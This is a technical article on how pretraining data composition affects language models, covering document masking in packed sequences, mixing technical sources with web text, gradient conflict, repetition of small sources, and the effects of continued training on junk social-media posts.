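Off-topic text can also affect what a model learns from the documents next to it. Packing usually puts unrelated documents side by side in a training sequence. Suppose a 2,048-token sequence holds a 300-token recipe, a 1,200-token chemistry table and the first 548 tokens of a news story.

Under causal masking, the standard method, a model predicts each token from all the earlier tokens in the sequence. When it predicts the story's 100th token, it can attend to 99 tokens of the story and 1,500 tokens about pancakes and melting points. The probability of a sequence of tokens x_1 to x_L is

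P = ∏_i P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Intra-document masking blocks attention at each document boundary, so the model predicts the story from the story alone. If d_ij is token j of document i, the probability becomes

P = ∏_i ∏_j P(d_ij | d_i1, …, d_i(j−1))

A perfect learner would make the same predictions with either method, because if a pipeline picks documents at random, the recipe and the table contain no information about the story. A real model has to learn from examples to ignore them.

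### The same text in four arrangements

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, measured what this costs. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, code, books, papers and Wikipedia articles. They used sequences of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens and compared four arrangements:

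- Random packing mixed documents from all sources and left attention open between them.
- Same-source packing filled each sequence from one source, such as Wikipedia or the code site GitHub, again with open attention.
- Related packing followed each document with the most similar one from a pool of about 3,000, judged by the words they shared. Attention was open here too.
- Masking blocked attention between documents.

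The team then measured perplexity on held-out documents, one document at a time, and asked closed-book trivia questions, with no reference text supplied.

| Arrangement | Average perplexity, 2,048 tokens | Average perplexity, 8,192 tokens | Perplexity on GitHub, 8,192 tokens | Closed-book score, 2,048 tokens | Closed-book score, 8,192 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 9.17 | 9.07 | 7.50 | 10.33 | 7.99 |
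| Same source | 8.83 | 8.85 | 7.01 | 11.12 | 7.92 |
| Related | 8.55 | 8.29 | 5.46 | 11.34 | 8.23 |
| Masked | 8.41 | 8.08 | 5.01 | 11.60 | 10.99 |

When the results are converted to loss, random packing was worse than masking by about 0.09 at the shorter length and 0.12 at the longer one. All four models trained on the same documents, but according to the two scaling formulas, the harm from random packing was similar to that of discarding 60% to 75% of the training text for a model of this size.

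The effect was largest on code. Packing code only with other code helped little, so an unrelated program seems to harm performance almost as much as unrelated prose does.

The perplexity test somewhat favours masking because it presented documents in isolation, as the masked model always saw them in training, and this may explain part of the gap. But a user's prompt rarely starts with an unrelated document either. Masking also gave the best closed-book scores, although those prompts contained 12 or 48 worked examples. Because the number of examples differed, the closed-book scores at the two lengths are not comparable.

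Masking attention between documents slowed training by 4% with attention software that handled document boundaries efficiently, but by 32% and 52% with two other implementations. These larger slowdowns help explain why most open-source training software of the time allowed attention across documents.

### Why random packing teaches poor use of context

In the example sequence, nothing in the first 1,500 tokens helps predict the story. Training on many such sequences does little to teach a model to use distant text, which it often needs to do in practice, for instance when a user pastes in a long report and asks about its first page. With masking, the model can attend only to text from the same document, so earlier text is more often useful.

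Zhao and colleagues tested this with prompts of 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Models trained with masking or related packing did better than the other two when that document was at the beginning or in the middle of the prompt. The masked model was therefore better at ignoring irrelevant documents despite no practice with them in pretraining. This conflicts with earlier work suggesting that distracting text in training helps a model use its context.

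The team also placed a random 256-token document before another document and measured how much attention the random one received. At the 256th token of the second document, the models trained with open attention still gave 45% to 52% of their attention to the first. Attention spread evenly over all the tokens would have given it about the same share.

This probably overstates the distraction. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* explains that language models give unusually high attention to the first few tokens of a sequence, whatever they are. In this test, those tokens belonged to the unrelated document. The comparison between models is more informative. When a line break separated the unrelated document from the text that followed, the masked model gave that document the smallest share of attention.

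A model can also learn to rely too heavily on its context. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports this problem when every question in the synthetic long-context data was based on supplied documents. This is a risk in search applications, where many retrieved documents are irrelevant. Training data may therefore need some examples in which the model should ignore the supplied text.

### When neighbouring documents are related

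Masking also prevents a model from learning connections between documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one article, related packing scored 10.30 at the shorter sequence length, compared with 8.29 for masking and 7.32 for random packing. At the longer length, the scores were 14.46, 12.60 and 10.53, respectively. Related packing also came slightly ahead on two tests with retrieved passages at the shorter length, but its lead was smaller than the variation in scores from the choice of worked examples.

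The order of the related documents also mattered. In a smaller test, with 300-million-parameter models and 13 billion tokens, Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them. Choosing each document for its similarity to the previous one gave a perplexity of 12.53, while choosing them all for their similarity to the first gave 13.50. Masking still gave the lowest perplexity, at 12.44.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found a similar division in models with 300 million parameters trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens of web text. Masking gave a lower loss on ordinary web pages but made no clear difference when the data included rephrased versions of them. Open attention was much better with groups of related news articles or web pages ordered by crawl date, but only when the models trained on the text more than once.

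Packing documents in different languages together may also be useful. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) combined languages such as English and Korean in one sequence and let attention cross document boundaries, so that the model could learn how the languages correspond.

### Small effects in short sequences, larger ones in long sequences

Later tests at short lengths found less benefit from masking. Hugging Face compared 1-billion-parameter models trained with and without it and found identical loss curves and nearly identical test scores. It also reports that Meta found masking had limited impact in the early, short-context training of Llama 3, but significant benefits when extending the model to long contexts.

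*KORMo* (2025) reports a modest gain from masking in models with 1.33 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens of filtered English web text. The average test score rose from 43.38 to 44.48, with improvements on all nine measures. The comparison appears to include only one model per setting, so some of the gain could be chance.

The studies may disagree about loss partly because they measured it differently. Loss curves usually show how well each model predicts its own training sequences, while Zhao and colleagues tested every model on separate documents. This difference cannot explain why Hugging Face found no gain in test scores, but the studies also differed in data, sequence length and training software.

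There is also a rival explanation for the benefit. Hugging Face cites work by Zhu and colleagues on a method called SkyLadder, which found that models often learn better from shorter contexts. Masking shortens the context a model can use, so it might help even if unrelated text were harmless. Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation:

- The KORMo team also limited attention to the previous 1,024 tokens without regard to document boundaries. This shortened the context but left the average score at 43.33, almost the same as with ordinary causal masking.
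- Related packing kept the full context length in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, yet it achieved about four fifths of masking's improvement in average perplexity.

Masking should matter more in long sequences because they contain more documents. If a sequence holds n documents of equal length, only about 1/n of the possible connections between tokens lie within a single document. With documents of 1,000 tokens, about 75% of the connections in a 4,000-token sequence cross a document boundary, compared with 98% in a 64,000-token sequence. Short documents are common. Hugging Face found that 80% to 90% of files in its Common Crawl and GitHub data were under 2,000 tokens.

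Software that skips the connections blocked by masking can therefore save a lot of computation. Speed was one reason Hugging Face used masking when it extended SmolLM3's context length from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, although masking had slightly slowed Zhao and colleagues' training runs, which used shorter sequences.

Tests of diffusion language models also found a larger benefit at greater lengths. These models fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so without masking, a document can affect both the one before it and the one after it. *UltraLLaDA* (2025) extended such a model to 128,000 tokens and found that masking gave the best overall score on one long-context benchmark. On another, the advantage of marking or masking document boundaries over plain joining grew with length. At short and moderate lengths, boundary markers alone tended to work better than masking. *LLaDA2.0* (2025)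 found masking more important in continued pretraining than the other techniques it compared.

Attention between packed documents can also slow the learning of new facts. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) found that models needed to process more documents during continued pretraining when the documents were packed together. Blocking attention between documents almost eliminated the difference.

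### What open models do now

Several recent open models, including SmolLM3 and the 10.8-billion-parameter KORMo, mask attention between packed documents throughout pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the largest example, a pair of models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, each trained on at least 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained without this masking. Because of the masking, unrelated documents in the same sequence should do little harm to the models that use it, however much off-topic text the corpus contains.

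Masking still slows training slightly. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, reports a slowdown of about 2% on one graphics processor. In addition to masking, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) restarts the position count at each document and excludes the document's first token from the loss, so that the model isn't trained to guess how a document starts without any context.

Not all training uses masking. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes masking for the stage that extends the context from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, but for earlier training it describes only the usual joining and splitting of documents. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) compared several attention designs without masking because some of the fast programs for running them did not support it.

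Masking also doesn't help when packing splits a document across sequences. Freeburg (2026) calculates in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that windows of 8,192 tokens split *Moby-Dick* into 35 fragments, and a model reading one fragment cannot see the others. The Olmo 3 team arranged documents to reduce such splits in the long-context stage of training, which substantially improved scores on long-context tests.

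### Off-topic text inside one document

If a chemistry table appears in the middle of a news story, document masking cannot separate them, because the pipeline treats the whole page as one document. The model then predicts the rest of the story with the table in its context and no end-of-text marker to show where the subject changed.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the marker between two unrelated documents with a line break, perplexity rose by 13.5–15.3% in the models trained with open attention. These models had evidently learned to treat the marker as a sign that earlier text was no longer relevant. The masked model, which had never seen text continue after a marker, did slightly better with the line break.

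An interrupted story also differs from a packed sequence because the story resumes. Its opening paragraphs still help to predict its ending, so training rewards the model for looking past the table. *NExtLong* (2025) uses a similar idea in a proposed training method, which divides a document into chunks and extends it with distracting text so that the model learns to connect distant parts. Some interruptions could therefore be useful practice, but this method adds the distracting text deliberately, so it isn't evidence that random off-topic passages help.

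No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of pretraining a model on pages that contain long off-topic passages. The closest is the GPT-2 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which replacing 32-token stretches of web text slightly raised the loss on clean text, but a chemistry table could be far longer than that.

Tests on trained models suggest that longer irrelevant passages are not necessarily much more distracting than shorter ones. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt lowers a model's preference for the right answer. The effect levelled off at about 50 tokens and was similar whether the text came before the question, after it or in the middle.

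The kind of text may matter more. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of misleading documents in long prompts of fixed length and found that a small share caused most of the drop in performance. Attention divides a fixed total among competing pieces of text, which explains this pattern. Suppose the right document has a weight of 100 and each of 100 harmless documents has a weight of 1, so the right one gets half the attention. Replacing ten harmless documents with misleading ones of weight 20 cuts its share by 24 points, to 26%. Replacing the other 90 as well cuts it by only another 21 points, to 5%. By this reasoning, a passage that resembles the surrounding page should distract a model more than an obviously unrelated table does.

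These two studies measured how models answer questions, not what they learn from interrupted pages. Studies that remove poor lines from training pages come closer to measuring that. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes training 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on a 10-billion-token web sample with either 8% or 25% of the data removed line by line. Models trained on either filtered version scored slightly higher than those trained on the full sample on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, and reached a given accuracy sooner. *FLUX* (2026) reports better results from deleting bad lines than from rejecting whole pages, but it also introduced a new quality filter at the same time.

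Neither result isolates the effect of distraction, because deleting poor lines also raises the share of useful text. The deleted lines were chosen for low quality, not for being off topic. *UltraX* (2026) gives a typical list of what such cleaning should remove: advertisements, navigation menus, boilerplate, gibberish and similar noise. A well-written passage on chemistry in the middle of a news story is none of these, so it would probably stay in the training data.

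## Real technical and reference sources mixed with web text

Most technical text enters a training corpus as whole documents, such as scientific papers, patents, court opinions, encyclopedia articles and manuals. Researchers can measure a source's effect by training models with and without it and giving them the same tests. In the experiments so far, removing one technical source usually changed general ability very little. Training on a corpus with many specialised sources gave scores nearly two points lower on everyday tests than training on web text alone, but adding carefully processed PDFs to web text raised scores.

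Transfer is the effect that training on one kind of text has on a model's ability with another. Transfer from patents to news is positive if training on patents makes a model better at predicting news, and negative if it makes the model worse. Even with no transfer, adding patents to a run of fixed length would raise the loss on news slightly, because the patents would displace other training text.

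### Removing one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole of the Pile and nine more on versions that each lacked one kind of source. They then trained every model further on a set of questions and answers, and tested it on 27 other question sets. These are the changes in score relative to the model trained on everything:

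| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score | Change on the most closely related questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social sources | 1% | +0.4 | – |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 (Wikipedia) |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | +1.0 (books) |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −1.4 | −4.1 (web) |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 | – |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | +2.2 (academic) |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 (biomedical) |
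| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | – |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −6.2 (web) |

General web text and books mattered most. Removing PubMed hurt performance on biomedical questions, as expected, but removing academic papers didn't hurt performance on academic questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web pages and books already covered the same topics.

The team trained only one model per setting, so many of the smaller changes are probably due to chance. Removing the social sources, 1% of the text, lowered scores on web questions by 3.7 and raised them by 3.5 on another group of questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether legal texts or academic papers slightly help or harm general ability, but it suggests that neither does much harm, even at about a tenth of the corpus. The extra training on questions may also have evened out some differences between the models.

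### Web text alone against a designed mixture

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens from different mixtures of the Pile's sources. Training on the mixture chosen by the Pile's designers, which includes many papers, legal documents and code files, gave an average score of 45.1 on 14 tests of common sense, reading and school science. A model trained only on the Pile's Common Crawl pages averaged 46.8.

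The web-only model gained most on HellaSwag, where it scored 44.1 against 37.4. It also did better on SciQ, a set of science questions (81.8 against 80.1), but worse on the reading test MultiRC (50.3 against 54.3). This pattern could have arisen without any interference from the specialised text, because the designers' mixture contained much less ordinary web text and none of the tests covered law, patents or programming.

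Web text alone was not the best training data either. Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each on random mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would give the lowest loss on web pages. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the predicted mixture averaged 47.3.

To see how the sources affect each other, they also fitted a simple linear equation to the tiny models' losses:

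L = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

L is the loss on one kind of text, x_i is the share of source i in training, and w_i is the fitted effect of that share on the loss. Because the shares add up to one, a change in the mixture changes the loss only through differences between the effects. If w is 0.5 for patents and 0.1 for web pages, moving 10% of the mixture from web pages to patents raises the loss by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.04.

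In this analysis, PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, appeared to lower the loss on every other source. This result is surprising, but the evidence for it is weak. PhilPapers makes up less than 1% of the Pile, the models were extremely small, and a more flexible equation predicted the ranking of mixtures better than the linear one.

### Long PDFs

Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) offers the best evidence that reference text can help. Its dataset has about 3 trillion tokens from PDFs, many of them long reports, government papers and manuals. The median document has about 5,300 characters, roughly twice the median of comparable web datasets.

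The team trained models with 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens each. Some models trained on PDFs alone, some on filtered web text alone, and others on web text mixed with 10%, 25% or 50% PDFs. The PDFs alone did about as well as the web text alone. The right mixture of the two did better than Nemotron-CC v2, the strongest web dataset in the comparison. The best result came from web text mixed with 25% FinePDFs-Edu, the tenth of the PDF documents with the highest educational scores.

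Hugging Face's 13 tests cover reading, general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and tables, so the gain was not confined to technical subjects. The main measure averages each dataset's rank across groups of tests, so it shows which dataset did better but not by how much.

Some of the PDFs have little to do with what users typically ask. One of the largest sources in the English part is a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records. Hugging Face suspects that deduplication missed them because the names and race descriptions vary from record to record. The dataset did well with these records included, but the team did not train a model without them, so the records' effect is unknown.

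Models scored best when the team deleted every table, and second best when it cleaned up only the faulty ones. The team chose to clean the faulty tables because only two of its tests required understanding tables, and the scores might understate the value of tables. The extraction software had also broken many tables by misaligning columns or losing headers, so the result does not show that intact tables do harm. The earlier comparison of web extractors found that preserving tables helped models answer questions about them.

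### Encyclopedias, books and code

Other evidence comes from models that already exist. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the models' training text into eight kinds and estimated how each kind affected the benefit of more data on 11 tests. They start from the scaling law's penalty for limited data, B / d^β for d training tokens, and multiply it by a factor for each source k:

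(u_k d)^(−γ_k u_k)

Here u_k is the source's share and γ_k is its effect on the test. Suppose encyclopedias make up 10% of 10 billion tokens and γ is −0.1 for a programming test. The factor is then (10^9)^0.01 = 1.23, so the penalty is 23% larger than if γ were zero.

A negative γ, which the researchers call interference, means that a source reduces the loss more slowly than the average rate for that test. The source may still help, so interference is weaker than negative transfer. By this measure, books and encyclopedias interfered with programming tests, while mathematics and code helped. Mathematics and books also seemed to work less well together than their separate effects would suggest. Hamidieh and colleagues caution that all these estimates are associations, because the 52 models differ in other ways too.

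As a check, they trained small models on the mixtures that their formula predicted to be best and worst for three tests, and on an equal mixture of all sources. HumanEval tests programming, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions. The scores are losses in bits per byte of the correct answer, so lower is better:

| Model and training length | Test | Equal mixture | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
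| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 million parameters, 3 billion tokens | HumanEval | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| | GSM8K | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| | IFEval | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| 150 million parameters, 5 billion tokens | HumanEval | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| | GSM8K | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| | IFEval | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture always beat the predicted worst. However, the equal mixture beat both on IFEval at the smaller size and did worse than both on GSM8K at the larger size. The formula evidently separates the extremes better than it predicts the performance of ordinary mixtures.

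The mixture predicted to be worst for HumanEval consisted largely of books and encyclopedias, and it raised the larger model's loss by 22%. That mixture also contained very little code or mathematics, so the result does not show that encyclopedias damage programming ability.

### Measuring agreement and conflict between sources

Gradients offer a more direct way to separate negative transfer from displacement. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on news and g_B the gradient of the loss on another source. A small training step of size η on the other source changes the loss on news by about −η g_A · g_B. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

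cos(g_A, g_B) = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

A cosine of 1 between the gradients from two sources means that both push the parameters in the same direction, and −1 means that they push in opposite directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2020 definition under which two gradients conflict if their cosine is negative.

For example, take a model with only two parameters and a gradient of (3, 4) on news. With a step size of 0.001, training on news alone lowers the loss on news by 0.025. The table shows what happens with three other sources, whose gradients are invented for illustration:

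| Other source | Its gradient | Cosine with news | Change in news loss after a step on the other source alone | Change in news loss after a step on an equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopedia | (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.024 | −0.0245 |
| Racing records | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | −0.0125 |
| Patents | (0, −5) | −0.8 | +0.020 | −0.0025 |

Training on the encyclopedia improves the model on news almost as much as training on news itself. The racing records only displace news, so when half the batch is news, the model makes half the progress it would make on an all-news batch. The patents conflict with news, and the model makes only a tenth of that progress. The loss on news still falls despite the conflict, so a falling loss curve cannot rule it out.

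A real gradient has one number for every parameter. In so many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so gradients from unrelated sources should have a cosine near zero. *TFGN* (2026) reports gradient cosines for a 398-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The average was 0.027 between prose and biomedical text and 0.418 between Python and JavaScript. These are absolute values, so they don't show whether the gradients conflict or agree. The model also used a method to prevent forgetting, and an ordinary model might give different values.

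Measurements that keep the sign come mainly from later stages of training. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) tracked the cosine between mathematics and question answering during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The cosine stayed near zero for the whole model, but individual parts of the network showed consistent conflict. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* trained on different wordings of the same tasks and found overall cosines that were positive and fairly high, even though many individual parameters were pushed in opposite directions. A single cosine for the whole model can therefore hide local conflict.

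The evidence that whole sources, such as patents and news, conflict during ordinary pretraining is much weaker. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) cites 2025 research attributing slow progress in language model training to opposing gradients from individual examples. Two news stories could conflict in this way, so the finding is not specific to technical text. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) reports fewer nearly opposite gradients when a program chooses examples from all sources together instead of from each source separately. If conflict turns out to matter, choosing examples this way might reduce it without removing any source.

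Gradients also group text differently from a reader sorting by topic. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that gradient similarity depended more on the format of an answer than on the task, both during and after pretraining. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) grouped the same documents by source, by meaning and by gradient, and got substantially different groups each time. The groups based on meaning and on gradients agreed least. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients should define what counts as a separate source. An engineering manual on a cookery site could thus be off topic and still teach a model something about recipes, because both contain numbered instructions.

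### How often a small source can repeat

Technical sources are often small, so developers repeat them to give them a useful share of training. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this in more than 2,000 training runs, using models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed large amounts of web text with limited amounts of mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers or text in another language. If the small source has D_s tokens and receives a share h of a run of D tokens, the number of repetitions is

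r = h D / D_s

A model's loss on the small source first fell and then rose as the model began to memorise it. The best number of repetitions grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20 in the main experiments. The usual limit is about four when all the training text repeats. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the steady supply of fresh web text, which slows memorisation.

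The limit depends on how many times the source is repeated, and only indirectly on its share of the training data. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model. The larger model trained for about five times as long, so both shares amount to roughly 20 repetitions. Larger models began to memorise sooner but reached a lower loss on the small source.

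The best number of repetitions also depended on sample size. For a 101-million-parameter model trained on both Wikipedia and scientific papers, it was about 30 for the smallest samples and below seven for the largest. The penalty for missing the exact optimum was small, particularly with the smaller samples.

To describe the falling value of repetition, the researchers use a formula from earlier work, in which r readings of a source are worth as much as

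1 + r_1 (1 − e^(−(r − 1) / r_1))

readings of fresh text. The constant r_1 sets how quickly the value runs out. If it is 10, then five readings are worth 4.3 fresh ones, 20 are worth 9.5, and 50 are worth only 10.9. A separate term in their scaling law raises the loss as the source's share grows, so a very large share eventually does more harm than good.

Common rules for setting shares can exceed these limits by accident. Chen and colleagues describe temperature sampling, which raises each source's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Several multilingual models use a T of 1.43 or 3.33. For a source that makes up 1% of the corpus, with the rest counted as one other source, these settings give shares of about 4% and 20%. Over a run the length of one pass through the corpus, the model would train on the small source about four times at the lower T and 20 times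 at the higher. The UniMax method avoids this by capping the number of repetitions.

Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the small source but did not measure general ability. The two scaling formulas can be used to estimate how much the loss on web text rises when the small source displaces some of that text, assuming the small source teaches the model nothing about other text. For the German example, the loss would rise by about 0.002 in the 539-million-parameter model and 0.02 in the 101-million-parameter one. A repeated manual or encyclopedia should therefore do little harm to general ability, provided its share of the training data is small.

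### Reference passages inside web pages

All these experiments mixed whole documents. None inserted long, unrelated reference passages into web pages, so the GPT-2 and packing experiments described earlier are still the closest evidence of what such insertions do.

A version of this problem occurred naturally in FinePDFs. The software that read scanned pages sometimes produced fluent, made-up prose when a page was blank or purely graphic. This happened on about 0.1% of pages. For one page of decorative handwriting, the software produced several paragraphs about networks and modern society. The team removed the made-up text and did not report how training on it would have affected a model.

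The size of the effect can be roughly estimated from the packing experiment. Random packing put unrelated text before nearly every document and raised the loss by about 0.1. If the harm is proportional to the share of pages affected, long off-topic passages in 1% of pages would raise the loss by about 0.001, close to the increase from displacing 1% of the tokens in a run of that size. This estimate could be too high or too low, because packed documents differ from an interrupted page.

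A direct test would need three corpora: unaltered web pages, the same pages with manuals added as separate documents, and the same pages with those manuals inserted into them. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of training on the manuals, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of interrupting the pages.

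## Junk posts fed to trained models, and text that destabilises training

Most of the experiments so far spread junk evenly through a whole training run. Junk can do far more harm when a model is trained on it all at once, after the rest of its training. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained finished models on only 1.22 million tokens of social media posts, which lowered their scores on reasoning, long-context and safety tests. The same posts would make up about a millionth of the text in a trillion-token pretraining run.

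### Short, popular posts as the last thing a model learns

The team drew on a million public posts from Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways:

- By engagement, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- By quality, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled posts as junk if they contained such things as conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about an ideal life. It agreed with human judges 76% of the time.

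Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions, made three passes over each set of posts in continued pretraining. The team then tuned every model on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B with junk defined by engagement:

| Junk share of the posts | School science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | Finding information in long prompts | Compliance with harmful requests (lower is better) |
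| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

More junk generally did more harm, but a mix with 20% junk did almost no more harm than the control posts alone. When junk was defined by quality, nearly all the harm to reasoning and long-context scores occurred at 100% junk. The reasoning score was 67.7 on pure junk but 77.6 when a fifth of the tokens came from higher-quality posts.

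Llama was the most sensitive of the four models. Replacing control posts with engagement junk lowered the reasoning score by 14.9 points in Llama, 4.5 in Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 in Qwen3 4B. On science questions answered without step-by-step reasoning, the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 57.8 to 52.7, while that of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 47.5 to 41.6. The larger model had no control run, so some of its decline may have come from the extra training itself.

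The study also reported scores for "dark" personality traits, but these were erratic. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after pure engagement junk. It also rose to 39.7 after the control posts, but only to 29.4 after an equal mix of the two.

### How much harm came from the junk itself

Continued pretraining can harm a finished model whatever the text. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama on as much ordinary web text from C4 as they had used of junk, its reasoning score fell to 66.6, about half the drop that pure junk caused. Its long-context score fell only to 90.3, so the long-context damage was more specific to the posts. Training on randomly chosen posts lowered the reasoning score to 66.8 and the long-context score to 76.4.

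The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, mattered at least as much as the choice of posts:

| Learning rate | Long-context score, control posts | Long-context score, pure junk | Direct science questions, control posts | Direct science questions, pure junk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 50.4 | 46.3 |
| 0.00001 (main experiments) | 89.7 | 71.0 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
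| 0.0001 | 40.3 | 11.6 | 37.0 | 25.2 |

At the highest rate, even the control posts lowered the long-context score by more than 50 points. At the lowest rate, junk posts lowered it by about four points more than the control posts did, though the model also learned less from the posts.

Some of the damage was to instruction following, which the final tuning partly restored. Before that tuning, the long-context score was 29.6 for models trained on junk posts and 80.7 for those trained on control posts. The tuning raised these scores to 71.8 and 90.9. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a similar loss in models trained for a long time on false statements. One model still gave the false answer that Marseille is the capital of France, but began to write like someone asking for tips on a travel forum.

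More instruction tuning did not fully restore the models' performance. Even after tuning on 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, Llama scored 17.3 points below its original level on reasoning and 9 points below on long prompts.

### Is it the length or the popularity?

Junk posts by the engagement criterion were both short and popular. To separate the two traits, the team selected posts by one at a time:

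| How the posts differed | Change in reasoning | Change in long-context score | Change in harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short instead of long | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popular instead of ignored | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Short length alone reproduced most of the long-context damage and all of the safety damage. The long-context result is plausible, since very short training texts contain no distant context to learn from. Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning. The model trained on short posts gave 402 wrong answers to the science questions, about 120 of them with no reasoning. The model trained on posts that were both short and popular gave 501 wrong answers, about 375 of them with no reasoning.

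It is unclear why popularity should matter. The junk was more negative and angrier than the control posts, but had a similarly varied vocabulary and fewer duplicates. The comparison matched the number of tokens, which matches the number of training steps only if the software packs posts together. Without packing, training on short posts would take at least three times as many steps.

Xing and colleagues reject the obvious criticism that their study merely confirms "garbage in, garbage out". They argue that popularity is not a measure of quality, so its effect could not be assumed in advance. They have softened their claims, however. In an earlier abstract they called data quality a cause of declining ability, while in the latest version they call the work a pilot study and say that the social effects of data "could be" a cause. No one seems to have published an independent replication.

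*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes a test of narrow training in which a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model trained for 1,000 steps, or about 2 million tokens, on one type of question from a larger instruction dataset. At the learning rate of the main Twitter/X experiments, the model's loss on the wider dataset rose by only 0.06. However, the questions were closely related to the wider dataset, so this was a much milder change than a switch to tweets.

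We can't infer from these results how a small amount of reference text, spread thinly through the data, affects pretraining. The junk posts were short and made up all of the text used to train the models further after pretraining, whereas a typical manual is long and sits among billions of other pages. Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerated much worse text, including shuffled words, when it was present from the start of training.

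### Why one block overwrites more than a thin spread

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning during later training. It can happen even if a model has enough capacity to learn both the earlier and the later text. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b. Its answer on recipes is a, and the right answer is 1. Its answer on flange tables is a + b, and the right answer is 0. The parameter a represents what the two kinds of text share.

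After training on recipes, a = 1 and b = 0, so the answer on tables is 1, which is too high. Training on a block of tables then lowers a and b equally until a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The answer on tables is now correct, but the answer on recipes has fallen from 1 to 0.5 because the block contained no recipes to keep a at 1.

If recipes and tables alternate, each recipe pushes *a* back towards 1 while the tables keep lowering *b*. Training ends at *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, where both answers are right, so whether these examples do lasting harm depends on their order.

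The result in this example also depends on the learning rate. After a block of 100 steps on tables, the answer on recipes is 0.91 with a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.57 with a learning rate of 0.01. A block in the middle of training does less lasting damage than one at the end, because the recipes that follow restore *a*.

*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which Kocmi and Bojar changed only the order of the training data. They trained English-to-Czech models for exactly one pass over 48.6 million sentence pairs. When the data moved from long sentences to short ones, the model lost its ability to produce long sentences. Ordering the data from short to long worked slightly better than shuffling it.

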